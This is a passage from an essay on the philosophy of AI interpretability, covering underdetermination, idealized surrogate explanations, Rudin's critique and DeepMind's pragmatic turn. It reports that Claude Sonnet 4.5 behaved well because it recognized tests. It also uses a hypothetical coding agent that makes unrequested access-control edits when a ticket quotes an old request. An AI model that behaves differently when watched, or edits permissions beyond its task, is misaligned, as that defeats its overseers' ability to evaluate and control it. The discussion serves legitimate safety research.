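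Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of check to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomized versions of each. Another language model then described each sampled feature based on texts where the feature was active. They scored each description by how well the model could use it to recognize where the feature was active in other examples.

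In many settings, descriptions of features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained networks, especially for the larger models. The scores fell to near chance in a control that gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared. These results suggest that a random network can preserve enough of the text's structure for an autoencoder to find features that are easy to describe. One feature in an untrained network responded to the word "trainers".

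Heap and colleagues don't conclude that features from trained networks are meaningless. Features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety of words than those in random networks, which tended to respond to one or a few. The description scores didn't reflect this difference.

Researchers can also randomize the surrogate and leave the target model alone. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) fixed parts of an autoencoder at or near random values and trained the rest. These versions scored 0.87 for the quality of their feature descriptions and 0.73 for making targeted changes to the model's knowledge, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained autoencoders. The paper also tested four kinds of autoencoder on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Each kind reproduced 71% of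 the variation, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations fairly well from the wrong list of features.

Sutter and colleagues also tried their very flexible alignments on random networks. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. A different algorithm reached over 80% on a small untrained network.

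Two further results suggest how to detect such false matches. When the alignment could use only straight directions, its accuracy rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. A flexible alignment had low accuracy on names it had not been fitted to. Passing such checks still doesn't establish which of several successful explanations is true.

### What a failed prediction refutes

Duhem argued that it is hard to eliminate rival explanations by testing a prediction from each, because physicists never test a hypothesis alone. They also rely on assumptions about their instruments and the conditions of the experiment. If a prediction fails, they learn that the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is false, but not which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem* credits him with the view that experiments do not straightforwardly refute hypotheses. Philosophers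 call this problem holist underdetermination.

Suppose the engineers believe that the coding agent edits access-control files only when it detects a request. They find a feature labelled "permission request", turn it off and predict that the edits will stop. A probe then finds no remaining representation of a request, but the edits continue. The engineers' belief may be false, but it could also be true and the result due to another fault. The feature's label may be wrong, or the autoencoder's dictionary (its learned list of features) may have split the concept of a request among several features, only one of which they turned off. The probe may have missed what remained of the representation. The test set may also contain mislabelled tickets.

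The method of intervention is another assumption. In a separate experiment, Yavuz gave a small language model multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 chosen neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Giving the chosen neurons their values from other questions also had almost no effect, because those values hardly varied between questions. The model depended on a nearly constant signal from these neurons, and zeroing them removed it. The prediction that zeroing would hurt performance succeeded, but it relied on the false assumption that zeroing removed information about the capital.

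Some later philosophers drew the stronger conclusion that people can keep any theory, whatever the evidence, by changing other assumptions. Ariew (1984), in *The Duhem Thesis*, distinguishes Duhem's claim from this broader one, which philosophers usually associate with both Duhem and W. V. Quine. Laudan, in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, objects that a belief can be logically possible and still unreasonable, and he quotes Duhem making a similar point.

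Laudan's reply works well for the coding agent, because the engineers can check most of their assumptions separately. They can reread the tickets, test the probe on activations from known requests and try a different kind of intervention. If they can keep the original belief only by blaming a new fault after every failure, they have good reason to drop it. However, they may then have to choose from only the explanations they have thought of.

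### Explanations that nobody has proposed

In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill warned against believing a hypothesis merely because it accounts for all the known phenomena. He thought that two conflicting hypotheses can sometimes do this fairly well, and that there are probably a thousand others that "our minds are unfitted to conceive" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*).

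Kyle Stanford developed this worry into the problem of unconceived alternatives. According to PhilPapers, in 2001 he revived a problem that Lawrence Sklar had raised in 1975. He argues from the history of science. Scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they knew of when the evidence equally supported a theory that nobody had yet imagined and that later scientists adopted. Scientists today are probably in a similar position. Van Fraassen's complaint about the best of a bad lot raises the same possibility, but Stanford offers historical evidence that it often happens.

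Neural networks give this argument some support. One small network used a Fourier transform to do clock arithmetic, which a list of the obvious ways to add would have left out. Swap tests don't solve the problem, because they can only test an algorithm that someone has already proposed. Méloux and colleagues point out that there is no systematic method for choosing which algorithms to test. For some of their small networks, they could list all 56 formulas for XOR up to a certain length that used only "and", "or" and "not", but no one can make such a list for a language model.

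Still, interpretability researchers have an advantage over most scientists because they can record every activation, repeat an experiment exactly and change any part of the network. Stanford's argument is therefore weaker against a narrow claim they can test directly, such as "this path can trigger an edit", than against a claim to have found the only explanation of the agent's behaviour.

### Simplicity, richer experiments and realism

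Choosing the simplest explanation that fits does not always resolve underdetermination. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend simplicity and similar virtues as guides for interpretability, and a preference for simplicity does exclude surrogates with needless parts. But Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest circuits still left more than one explanation, and they doubt that anyone should reject a very different account because it uses one extra neuron. In the two-path network, choosing the smallest circuit even excludes the true explanation, which contains both A and B. Simplicity would help more if there were independent evidence that training favours simple mechanisms of the relevant kind.

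Richer experiments are a better remedy when several paths can produce the same behaviour. Adding questions can only shrink the set of perfect surrogates. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two networks that, at the delay studied, give the same outputs for the same inputs with the same probabilities. One contains a feedback loop and the other is a one-way chain. Testing their outputs at that delay could never tell them apart, but recording a single internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

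He and colleagues also work out how many experiments a claim needs. Let d be the average amount of information per trial that separates the true mechanism from the closest mechanism on which the claim is false, when researchers choose their experiments as well as possible. If d is zero, no amount of data can establish the claim reliably. Otherwise, for a chance of error of at most α, a procedure that is sure to establish the claim needs on average at least

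log(1/α) / d

trials. For α = 0.05 and d = 0.01, that is about 300. If some parts of the network are off limits, d may be zero even though researchers can see everything else.

They applied the method to seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters and established 220 of 223 claims about circuits, and one about a mechanism for refusing requests. Their results also show that underdetermination is not universal. In each of five models with the same design as GPT-2 small but different random seeds, exactly one pair of the 144 attention heads was enough, by the standard they had set, to carry the answer to a language task. GPT-2 small itself needed three heads. But researchers can establish that some set of at most three heads is enough without knowing which set the model normally relies on, because several sets may be enough.

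The harder problem is choosing the right experiments. In the two-path network, the table lists every change to a single part. In a language model, a backup path may become active only on certain inputs, and researchers don't know in advance which changes will reveal it. When several explanations still fit the evidence, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them rather than picking one.

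A network may follow one particular set of steps even if the evidence can't show which, just as the earth moved before anyone could prove it, so underdetermination does not refute realism. The paper favours a pragmatic view but concedes this. It argues that a realist who claims to have found the true mechanism still needs evidence that singles it out. This seems right, although some rival explanations matter less than others. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, so an engineer can use either.

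The company can't be so relaxed about the two accounts of its coding agent, because their predictions differ.

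## False simplifications that still explain

Even if the company knew exactly how its coding agent decides, people would need a shorter account, and a short account of something so complicated will probably be false in places. Scientists accept this in their own models. An idealization is a deliberate falsehood in a model, which goes further than leaving something out. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, gives the example of the London Tube map, which omits detail but also shows winding tunnels as straight.

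### Three kinds of idealization

*Three Kinds of Idealization* (Weisberg, 2007) sorts idealizations by scientists' reasons for making them. In Galilean idealization, scientists simplify to make a calculation possible. A physicist may ignore friction, for example, and expect to put it back when better mathematics or faster computers allow. Minimalist idealization keeps only the factors that matter most to an outcome, so that people can see which they are, and scientists don't intend to put the rest back. In multiple-models idealization, scientists keep several models that contradict one another because no single model does everything they want. Chemists, for instance, use both valence bond and molecular orbital models of molecules, although the two rest on incompatible assumptions.

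In *Depth*, Strevens argues that a good minimalist idealization distorts only factors that are not difference-makers. A difference-maker is a factor whose change would change the outcome being explained. Other factors may influence the outcome, but too weakly to affect whether it occurs. Gas molecules collide, for example, but their collisions don't affect whether the gas obeys Boyle's law, by which pressure rises as volume falls. A physicist explaining the law can therefore assume that molecules never collide.

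The rule works only if scientists can separate the contributions of different factors, and *Models Don't Decompose That Way* argues that many of the best scientific models don't allow this. Neural networks can pose the same difficulty. In the credit model from the SHAP example, a past default raised the risk twice as much for someone who also rented, so the default has no single contribution for a surrogate to get right. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* offers a different justification for models that distort difference-makers throughout. Physically very different systems can show the same large-scale patterns, and a distorted model can explain a pattern because it shows that pattern too. On that view, a surrogate could explain a pattern in a network's behaviour while being wrong about the steps behind it.

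### Where the ideal gas law stops working

The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they took up no room and did not attract one another. For one mole of gas it gives the pressure as P = RT/V, where V is the volume, T is the temperature and R is a constant. The van der Waals equation corrects both falsehoods:

P = RT/(V − b) − a/V².

The constant b allows for the room that the molecules take up, which raises the pressure, and a allows for their attraction, which lowers it. For carbon dioxide, a is 3.64 L² bar/mol² and b is 0.0427 L/mol. At 350 K (77 °C), RT is 29.1 L bar/mol, and the two formulas give these pressures for one mole:

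| Volume (litres) | Ideal gas law (bar) | Van der Waals (bar) | Ideal ÷ van der Waals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.164 | 1.160 | 1.003 |
| 1 | 29.1 | 26.8 | 1.09 |
| 0.1 | 291 | 144 | 2.02 |
| 0.0648 | 449 | 450 | 1.00 |
| 0.055 | 529 | 1,163 | 0.46 |

At 25 litres the molecules are so far apart that neither falsehood matters, and the ideal law's pressure is only 0.3% too high. At 0.1 litre, the room the molecules take up would raise the pressure from 291 to 508 bar, but their attraction lowers it by 364 bar, so the ideal law gives about twice the van der Waals pressure. At 0.055 litre, the room they take up raises the pressure more than their attraction lowers it, and the ideal law gives less than half the van der Waals pressure.

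In between, at about 0.065 litre, the ideal law agrees with the van der Waals equation again, but only because its two errors cancel. Someone who tested the ideal law only at that volume would conclude that it works for highly compressed gas. A surrogate can match a network on a narrow set of inputs by the same kind of accident.

An idealization therefore has a range, and physicists can often work out the range in advance. Expanding the van der Waals equation gives

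PV/RT = 1 + (b − a/RT)/V + b²/V² + …

The ideal law keeps only the first term, 1. For carbon dioxide at this temperature the next term is −0.082/V, with V in litres, so the ideal law is accurate to within 1% as long as the volume is more than about 8 litres. Jones argues in *Don't Blame the Idealizations* that such conditions help to determine what an idealized hypothesis claims, so its idealizations do not make it false. On this account, a realist can accept the ideal law for thin gases as true, provided its users keep to those conditions.

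Whether an overestimate or an underestimate is more dangerous depends on the use. An engineer who used the ideal law to design a tank would make the walls needlessly strong at 0.1 litre and, by van der Waals's figures, far too weak at 0.055 litre. If the gas had to push a piston, the overestimate at 0.1 litre would be the dangerous error, because the piston might not move. The van der Waals equation is also an idealization and overstates the pressure of real carbon dioxide at very high densities, so the last row of the table compares two models and isn't reliable enough for designing tanks. A surrogate for the coding agent can also err in either direction. If it predicts too many edits to access-control files, reviewers waste time, but if it predicts too few, nobody is watching when the agent makes an unrequested edit.

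### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks people should not rely on surrogates at all when much is at stake. She argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019) that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People explain a black box with a second, simpler model.
2. If the simpler model agreed with the black box in every case, it could do the same job, and nobody would need the black box.
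3. So wherever people do need the black box, the explanation must sometimes be wrong about it.
4. In decisions about bail, loans or medical treatment, nobody should rely on an explanation that may be wrong about the case at hand.
5. For many such decisions, a model that people can read directly is about as accurate as a black box.
6. So people should use the readable model and stop explaining black boxes.

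In 2021, Boris Babic and colleagues raised a related worry about health care. They called the apparent advantage of such explanations "fool's gold" because the explanations lead people to think, wrongly, that they understand the system.

The fifth premise has good support in some fields. The two-factor bail checklist did as well as much larger models, so a court has little reason to buy a larger one. But nobody has a checklist that can write software, and Fleisher points out that many developers also find neural networks significantly more accurate at translation and image recognition.

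The second premise holds for a surrogate that covers the whole target model but fails for one that covers a single decision. LIME's formula describes a network only near one input, so even a formula that agreed perfectly with the network there could not replace the network. Such an explanation need not be wrong near that input, though it might still reach the network's answers by different steps.

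### Surrogates as idealized models

Fleisher concedes that surrogates compute something different from the target model and sometimes disagree with it, but he denies that this prevents them from giving people a significant degree of understanding. The ideal gas law also misdescribes how pressure comes about and is inaccurate in some conditions, yet students who learn it still understand something about gases. He names three benefits of idealization and finds all of them in LIME.

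False simplifications can still explain, partly because they are simple. A person could work out LIME's linear formula with pen and paper, for example. Simplifications can also explain through what philosophers call flagging. The maker of a model gives a factor an obviously false value, often zero, to tell competent readers that the factor doesn't matter. LIME does something similar when it greys out the unimportant parts of an image. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier meant to distinguish wolves from huskies and found that the classifier was relying on the snow in the background.

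The third benefit is focus, which Fleisher illustrates with an example from biology. Vampire bats need to feed every night, and a bat that has fed will regurgitate blood for one that hasn't. Biologists explain how this could have evolved by modelling it as a repeated game in which bats that return favours do best in the long run. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction affect evolution, but leaving them out makes it easier to see the benefit of returning favours. LIME likewise ignores large changes to an input. It may give an applicant's existing loans no weight even though an enormous change in them would reverse the decision, because an applicant can more easily act on advice about a small change in income.

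This third benefit goes beyond what Strevens's rule allows, because it involves distorting real difference-makers. Potochnik argues in *Idealization and Many Aims* that idealizing difference-makers can promote genuine understanding if those difference-makers are unimportant to the researchers' immediate interests. So whether an idealization is good depends partly on who is using it and what for.

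Fleisher's argument defeats the claim that surrogates can never explain, which is all he intends. He grants that LIME and SHAP often disagree and that successful uses may be rare at present. He also sets a stricter condition for explanations that people have a right to. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused the loan because of low income, income has to be what drove the decision. LIME also differs from the ideal gas law in that physicists know well where the gas law stops working, while an applicant who receives a list of weighted factors usually doesn't know how far from their own case the list still holds.

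Páez also defends simple surrogates, as tools that people can use, but denies that they are either Galilean or minimalist idealizations. A Galilean idealizer expects to restore the missing detail one day. Nobody wants to do that to a rule list, because it would then become the model it was meant to explain. He also thinks a rule list can't be minimalist, because many equally accurate lists usually exist that use different factors, whereas a factor either makes a difference to an outcome or doesn't.

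The second half of Páez's argument is too quick. His evidence that many rule lists do equally well comes from work on readable models trained directly on data about the world. But a surrogate's target is a network, and engineers can change one of the network's inputs and see whether its output changes. Two rule lists may agree with the network equally often even though only one correctly identifies which inputs affect its output. Páez's criticism of local methods such as LIME, on which Fleisher relies, is better supported. He cites experiments in which adding the same constant to all the input data left a model's performance unchanged but made several explanation methods give incorrect answers.

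In *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, Oh (2024) answers Rudin by defending scientists who use such methods to make discoveries. A fully accurate explanation of a complex model would be as hard to follow as the model, so any usable explanation contains some falsehood. Oh thinks this is acceptable if people know where the explanation departs from the truth and test what they infer from it. Oh's main example is a 2024 study by Klein and colleagues of pancreas tissue from people with type 2 diabetes. Explanations of the study's best classifier pointed to two less-studied kinds of hormone-producing cell and to nerve structures, and away from the insulin-producing cells that researchers usually emphasize. The explanations also led the researchers to measure the distance between clusters of hormone-producing cells and fat cells, which was significantly shorter in people with diabetes after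 adjustment for age, sex and body mass.

In that study the explanation only had to suggest where to look. Tissue measurements supported the finding, and would have done so even if the explanation had misdescribed the classifier. A safety team that offers a surrogate as evidence about its agent has no such support unless it runs separate tests. Oh limits the defence to models trained on labelled data for scientific use, excludes generative models such as the coding agent, and admits that nobody has yet made "knowing where the explanation departs from the truth" measurable.

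### Sullivan's test

Sullivan agrees with Fleisher that being false is not enough reason to reject a surrogate. But she doubts that existing methods succeed in the way the ideal gas law does, and compares them with an idealization that failed. The Dutch health institute RIVM had a model of nitrogen pollution in which nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The cut-off saved computing time, but it made farms appear responsible for a disproportionate share of the pollution, and the institute later removed it.

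In an invented example, a road and a farm each emit 100 tonnes of nitrogen, and 60 tonnes of the road's nitrogen lands more than 5 kilometres away. The model counts 40 tonnes from the road and 100 from the farm, so the road's share of the pollution drops from 50% to 29%. The same cut-off might do no harm in a study of the air beside a motorway, but it fails when the purpose is to divide the blame, because the result depends heavily on how far each source's nitrogen travels.

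Sullivan proposes five stages for evaluating the idealizations in a surrogate:

1. Purpose: what the explanation is for, such as understanding a decision or helping someone to change it.
2. Practice: which kind of idealization the makers are using, and why it suits the purpose.
3. Ideals: the values behind that practice, such as simplicity and isolating the difference-makers.
4. Rules: tests that turn those values into something people can check.
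5. Presentation: whether the people who receive the explanation understand its purpose and its limits.

An idealization fails if it falls short at any stage or if the stages don't fit together. Sullivan takes minimalist idealization as a working hypothesis for the fourth stage and derives three possible rules from Strevens. Let b be the black box and e the surrogate.

- Same mapping: b(x) = e(x) for every input x.
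- Removable irrelevant features: b(X − Y) = b(X), where X is the full input and Y is any set of features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant.
- Probabilistic version: the probability that one of the other rules holds for an input is above some threshold t.

The first rule requires perfect behavioural fidelity. According to Sullivan, a 2019 comparison found that the best method only approached 85% agreement with the black box, and LIME often scored lower. She adds that people usually want to know the reasons for a decision, and a surrogate could reproduce every decision without revealing those reasons.

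The second rule comes closer to capturing the reasons for the agent's behavior. If the coding agent responds to the security team's name, the one-sentence surrogate that mentions only the request may still fit every ticket on file. But when engineers delete the name from a permissions ticket and keep the request, the agent stops making the edit, so the name matters. Taken literally, the first rule would catch this too, since "every input" includes tickets without the name. But engineers can check agreement only on a sample, and the second rule directs them to the informative cases.

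The second rule also has weaknesses. An explanation that lists every feature as relevant passes automatically, so the rule must also require brevity. It can also miss a relevant feature when another feature serves as a backup. If the agent reads the team's name in both the sender line and the signature, and either is enough, an explanation that mentions only the sender line passes, because deleting the signature changes nothing. And with 20 supposedly irrelevant features, there are more than a million sets to remove. Sullivan knew of no experiment that applied the rule to LIME or SHAP. Interpretability researchers run a similar test on circuits, but they usually switch off all the parts outside the circuit at once.

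The probabilistic version is easier to satisfy, and Sullivan thinks it may suit engineers who are looking for bugs. She doubts that it suits someone who wants the actual reason for a decision rather than the most probable one. She thinks even a threshold of 0.8 may be too low to show that a surrogate has found the causes.

She concludes that LIME and SHAP are at serious risk of distorting factors that make a difference, not just those that don't. Neither method matches the black box perfectly, and a 2020 study by Slack and colleagues got both to produce explanations that hid the most important feature. Her judgement is qualitative and depends on the working hypothesis that the methods aim at minimalist idealization.

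Counterfactual explanations fail for a different reason. They list small changes to an input that would have reversed the decision, such as paying off part of a debt. Their defenders say they can't be false, because testing the black box confirms that each change would work. But someone has to select a few changes from a great many, and the selection depends on the purpose. An applicant who wants a loan next time needs changes they can make, so useful advice will leave out their race or gender, even if it made the largest difference. Sullivan doesn't object to the omission if the bank presents the list as advice, but a list presented as the reason for the refusal hides the discrimination.

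Advice must be right about the world as well as the model. The model may treat income and working hours as independent, but a real applicant can seldom raise one without changing the other. According to Sullivan, most methods for generating advice aren't designed to represent such connections. Few researchers study how people interpret the explanations. Páez cites a survey of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual methods, only 36 of which included a user study.

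As a remedy, Sullivan suggests switching to multiple-models idealization, which would use LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals together so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses. Slack and colleagues found that attacks designed to fool LIME did not work on SHAP, although attacks designed for SHAP did affect LIME. However, this approach would need a way to combine conflicting explanations, and ordinary users may find several explanations more confusing than one. Sullivan thinks the remedy may be useful only to engineers who audit models.

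### Exceptions and rare hazards

Whether a factor makes a difference depends on the conditions. The attraction between carbon dioxide molecules hardly affects the pressure at 25 litres but lowers it by hundreds of bar at 0.1 litre. The same can be true of factors in a network. Suppose the coding agent does respond to requests, as its surrogate implies, but can't tell a new request from an old one quoted at the bottom of the ticket. On 9,999 tickets out of 10,000, the quoted text contains no request to change permissions, and deleting it doesn't change what the agent does. Engineers who test Sullivan's second rule on those tickets will correctly find the quoted text irrelevant. On the remaining ticket, the quoted text does contain such a request, and the agent makes an edit that nobody wanted.

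A surrogate that ignores quoted text is then a good idealization for a developer who wants to know why the agent made a particular edit, since it will almost always give her the right answer. It would satisfy the probabilistic rule even with a threshold of 0.999. But the safety team has claimed that unrequested edits occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks, and this fault alone produces ten times as many. Potochnik's permission to distort difference-makers doesn't apply to the team, because the team is interested in these rare edits.

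Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that such omissions are unavoidable. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte. Much of a model's complexity handles cases that no simple rule gets right, so a short explanation loses those cases first, and risks often arise in them. They quote the psychologist Bob Rehder, who found that explaining encourages learners to look for general patterns and can make them overlook exceptions.

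Some of their evidence comes from interpretability research. Researchers found a neuron in BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but on a different data set it responded most strongly to other kinds. A DeepMind team spent months identifying the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, that carried out one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those parts performed worse, which suggests that other parts were also involved.

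The best reply is that an explanation doesn't have to do everything the model does. Hendrycks and Hiscott assume otherwise, as Rudin does in her second premise, when they suggest that if a paragraph could capture a model's behaviour, developers could have built a far simpler model. Fleisher's idealized models have a narrower purpose, and a collection of them, each with its own stated range, can cover more than any one could. A short explanation can also lead people to exceptions. LIME's simple formula revealed that a classifier relied on snow, so anyone could predict that it would fail on a husky in the snow. Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote in May 2025 that the returns from interpretability had been "roughly nonexistent", but written descriptions of activations, used in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, have since led researchers to faulty training data. The approach Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer,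 which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, also compresses the model and could miss exceptions for the same reason.

The reply refutes the claim that short explanations are useless for safety, but it doesn't show that a short explanation, or a collection of them, has captured every dangerous exception. Physicists can calculate when the terms missing from the ideal gas law will start to matter, but nobody has a comparable formula for a language model. Engineers can instead restore one omitted factor at a time, for instance by adding quoted requests to ordinary tickets, and check whether the surrogate's predictions still hold. Luo and Chua (2026) argue in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* that physicists can likewise justify an idealization without reversing it completely. Such checks can reveal the coding agent's fault if someone thinks to test quoted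 text.

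## Usefulness as the only test

For an instrumentalist, a surrogate is good if it helps people do something, such as catch dangerous requests, better than they could without it. An instrumentalist therefore doesn't have to work out which falsehoods in a surrogate are harmless. Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind moved towards this standard in 2025, after years of trying to describe how networks really work.

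### Google DeepMind's change of course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained why the team had dropped its goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. Sparse autoencoders still left significant errors, and networks often compensate for parts that researchers switch off, which makes experiments harder to interpret. Meanwhile, models had begun to do things worth studying directly, such as recognizing when someone is testing them. Researchers had also learned to train a flaw into a model so they could check explanations of the flaw against the truth.

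The team now starts from a "North Star", its term for a goal that matters for future AI systems, such as stopping them from behaving differently when tested. Nobody can measure success on systems that don't exist yet, so the researchers choose a proxy task on today's models that has an objective result and tracks progress towards the goal. A proxy task is good enough if success on it would make the researchers believe they had come closer to the North Star. They try the simplest methods first and turn to complicated ones only when those fail.

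Their main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour in Anthropic's existing alignment tests, because it had become good at recognizing tests and behaved well in them. Researchers computed the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this difference from the model's activations during the tests, misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers understood little about how the model recognized tests, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this subtraction.

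Even here, the result's usefulness depends on a claim about the model's internals. The subtracted direction might have represented more than the model's recognition that it was being tested, in which case removing it could have caused the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind's researchers doubt this happened, but they say it needs checking. An auditor who wants to know how Sonnet behaves in real use has to rule this possibility out.

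Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, says he wants insights that are both true and useful. Objective tasks stop researchers from fooling themselves about what is true, and the North Star stops them from collecting truths that don't matter. So Nanda is not a strict instrumentalist. Like a realist who uses the no-miracles argument, he treats practical success as evidence that an account is right. But he doesn't require the account to be complete, and he will use a method that comes with no account at all.

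### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. For the first half of the year, it measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild activations from a few features. Nanda says he learned little from this. Nobody knew how small the error had to be before an autoencoder became useful for anything.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, then tried a practical task, training probes to detect harmful requests. They tested the probes on different data, including unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to trick a model into complying. They compared ordinary linear probes, which read a weighted sum of all the activations, with probes that read only a few of an autoencoder's features. They expected the second kind to work better on unfamiliar prompts because it would rely on a few relevant concepts and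 ignore accidental patterns in the training data.

Each probe's score was its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes that used a single feature could not fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. The autoencoder had also discarded relevant information, since a linear probe applied to its reconstructions lost less than 0.001 on the training data but 0.048 on the unfamiliar prompts.

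Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader comparison on 113 classification tasks, such as spotting front-page headlines. They imagined an engineer who tries several kinds of probe and uses whichever does best on a validation set, and asked whether adding autoencoder probes to the collection would improve results on new data. On average it did not, even when training data were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled. Autoencoder probes beat the alternatives on only 2.2% of the data sets.

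Their follow-up shows how much such results depend on what the autoencoder probes are compared with. When they let these probes use features from the whole text, not just its last word or word fragment, the probes' share of wins rose to 19.6%. That result alone would have looked like a success, but the share fell to 8.7% once they gave the ordinary probes a comparable way to use the whole text.

One of their failures occurred because a feature for mentions of living rooms responded to the English words but not to their French translation. The feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French.

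These results are a good reason to use linear probes for detecting harmful requests. They are weaker evidence about whether an autoencoder's features are real. Smith and colleagues list several possible explanations for their result. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the concepts the network uses, in which case even a perfect list of features would not help. Or the autoencoder may have missed the relevant concepts, which is plausible because Korznikov and colleagues recovered so few of the known features in their artificial test. Or it may have learned the misleading patterns just as well as the relevant ones. As Duhem would have expected, the researchers can't tell from the failed prediction which of their assumptions was wrong.

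A surrogate's usefulness also depends on the task. Autoencoders did well when researchers didn't know what they were looking for. In an early version of the harmful-request experiment, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. Smith and colleagues checked their data and found that only the harmless examples contained questions. They corrected the data, which probably helped the linear probe that later performed best. Nanda concludes that autoencoders are good at suggesting hypotheses, while simpler tools are better at detecting or changing a concept that researchers can already name.

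### The case for full understanding

Four days after Nanda's talk, Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the older aim in a personal capacity. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values. Each printout gives a little information, but the overall picture can be badly wrong. A debugger, which shows the program's state directly, quickly exposes assumptions that the programmer didn't know they were making. Gao also argues that people who fix a model without knowing why the fix works can't tell when it will stop working, and that future systems will probably differ a great deal from today's.

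Gao also argues that ambitious work can get objective feedback. Researchers can replace a feature's real activations with those predicted from its explanation and see whether the model still performs well. They can also switch off everything outside a circuit and check performance again. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, which Gao takes to mean that there is plenty of progress left to measure. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads to explain how a small model completes sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Gao and colleagues can now explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen much smaller parts. However, they did this in new models trained to be easy to interpret, and have not yet shown that the method works on existing ones.

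One critic replied under Gao's post that full understanding is probably impossible, because AI systems absorb much of the world's detail and no person can hold all of it in mind. Even if a person needs to answer only one question at a time, they would have to show that nothing hidden elsewhere in the network overturns the answer. If Gao would settle for strong evidence without proof, the critic sees little difference between Gao's approach and the pragmatic one. The critic still wants people to pursue Gao's research, partly because it is more likely to apply to future systems.

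The pragmatists face objections too. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Google DeepMind agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity but thinks too many already do. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* objects that ambitious work might one day guarantee that an AI reports its beliefs honestly, while pragmatic work seems only to strengthen existing safety strategies. Nanda had already answered this point in July 2025, when he told Robert Wiblin that people should not expect guarantees from any field of safety research.

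Much of this dispute is about how to divide researchers' time, but the two camps differ more sharply over what counts as evidence of progress. Google DeepMind wants to judge even ambitious work by its results on practical tasks, while Gao would count a more faithful circuit as progress before anyone has found a use for it.

### Explanations that models give of themselves

Verbal explanations are a hard test for the instrumentalist standard because they can help people without being true. When asked why it gave an answer, a language model will produce fluent reasons whether or not they affected the answer.

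Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure how much such reasons help someone predict the model. Their method has four steps:

1. A model answers a question, for example whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a similar question from the same data set, in which at most two facts differ, such as the patient's age and cholesterol.
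3. A second model, the predictor, sees the first answer and guesses how the first model will answer the similar question. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the similar question, and the researchers check both guesses.

Their score, the normalized simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

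If the predictor is right on 70 of 100 questions without explanations and 79 with them, the explanations remove 9 of the 30 errors, for a score of 0.30. Mayne and colleagues call this a measure of faithfulness, but it concerns only the outputs, not the steps inside the network.

The study tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped on average, with scores from 11% to 37%.

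Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about itself that other models' explanations lack. But the other models' explanations still achieved roughly 90% of the gain. Another model can't report what happened inside the first one. It can only give sensible reasons for the answer, which may be true if the two models reason alike. So most of the usefulness the score measures doesn't require a model to report on itself.

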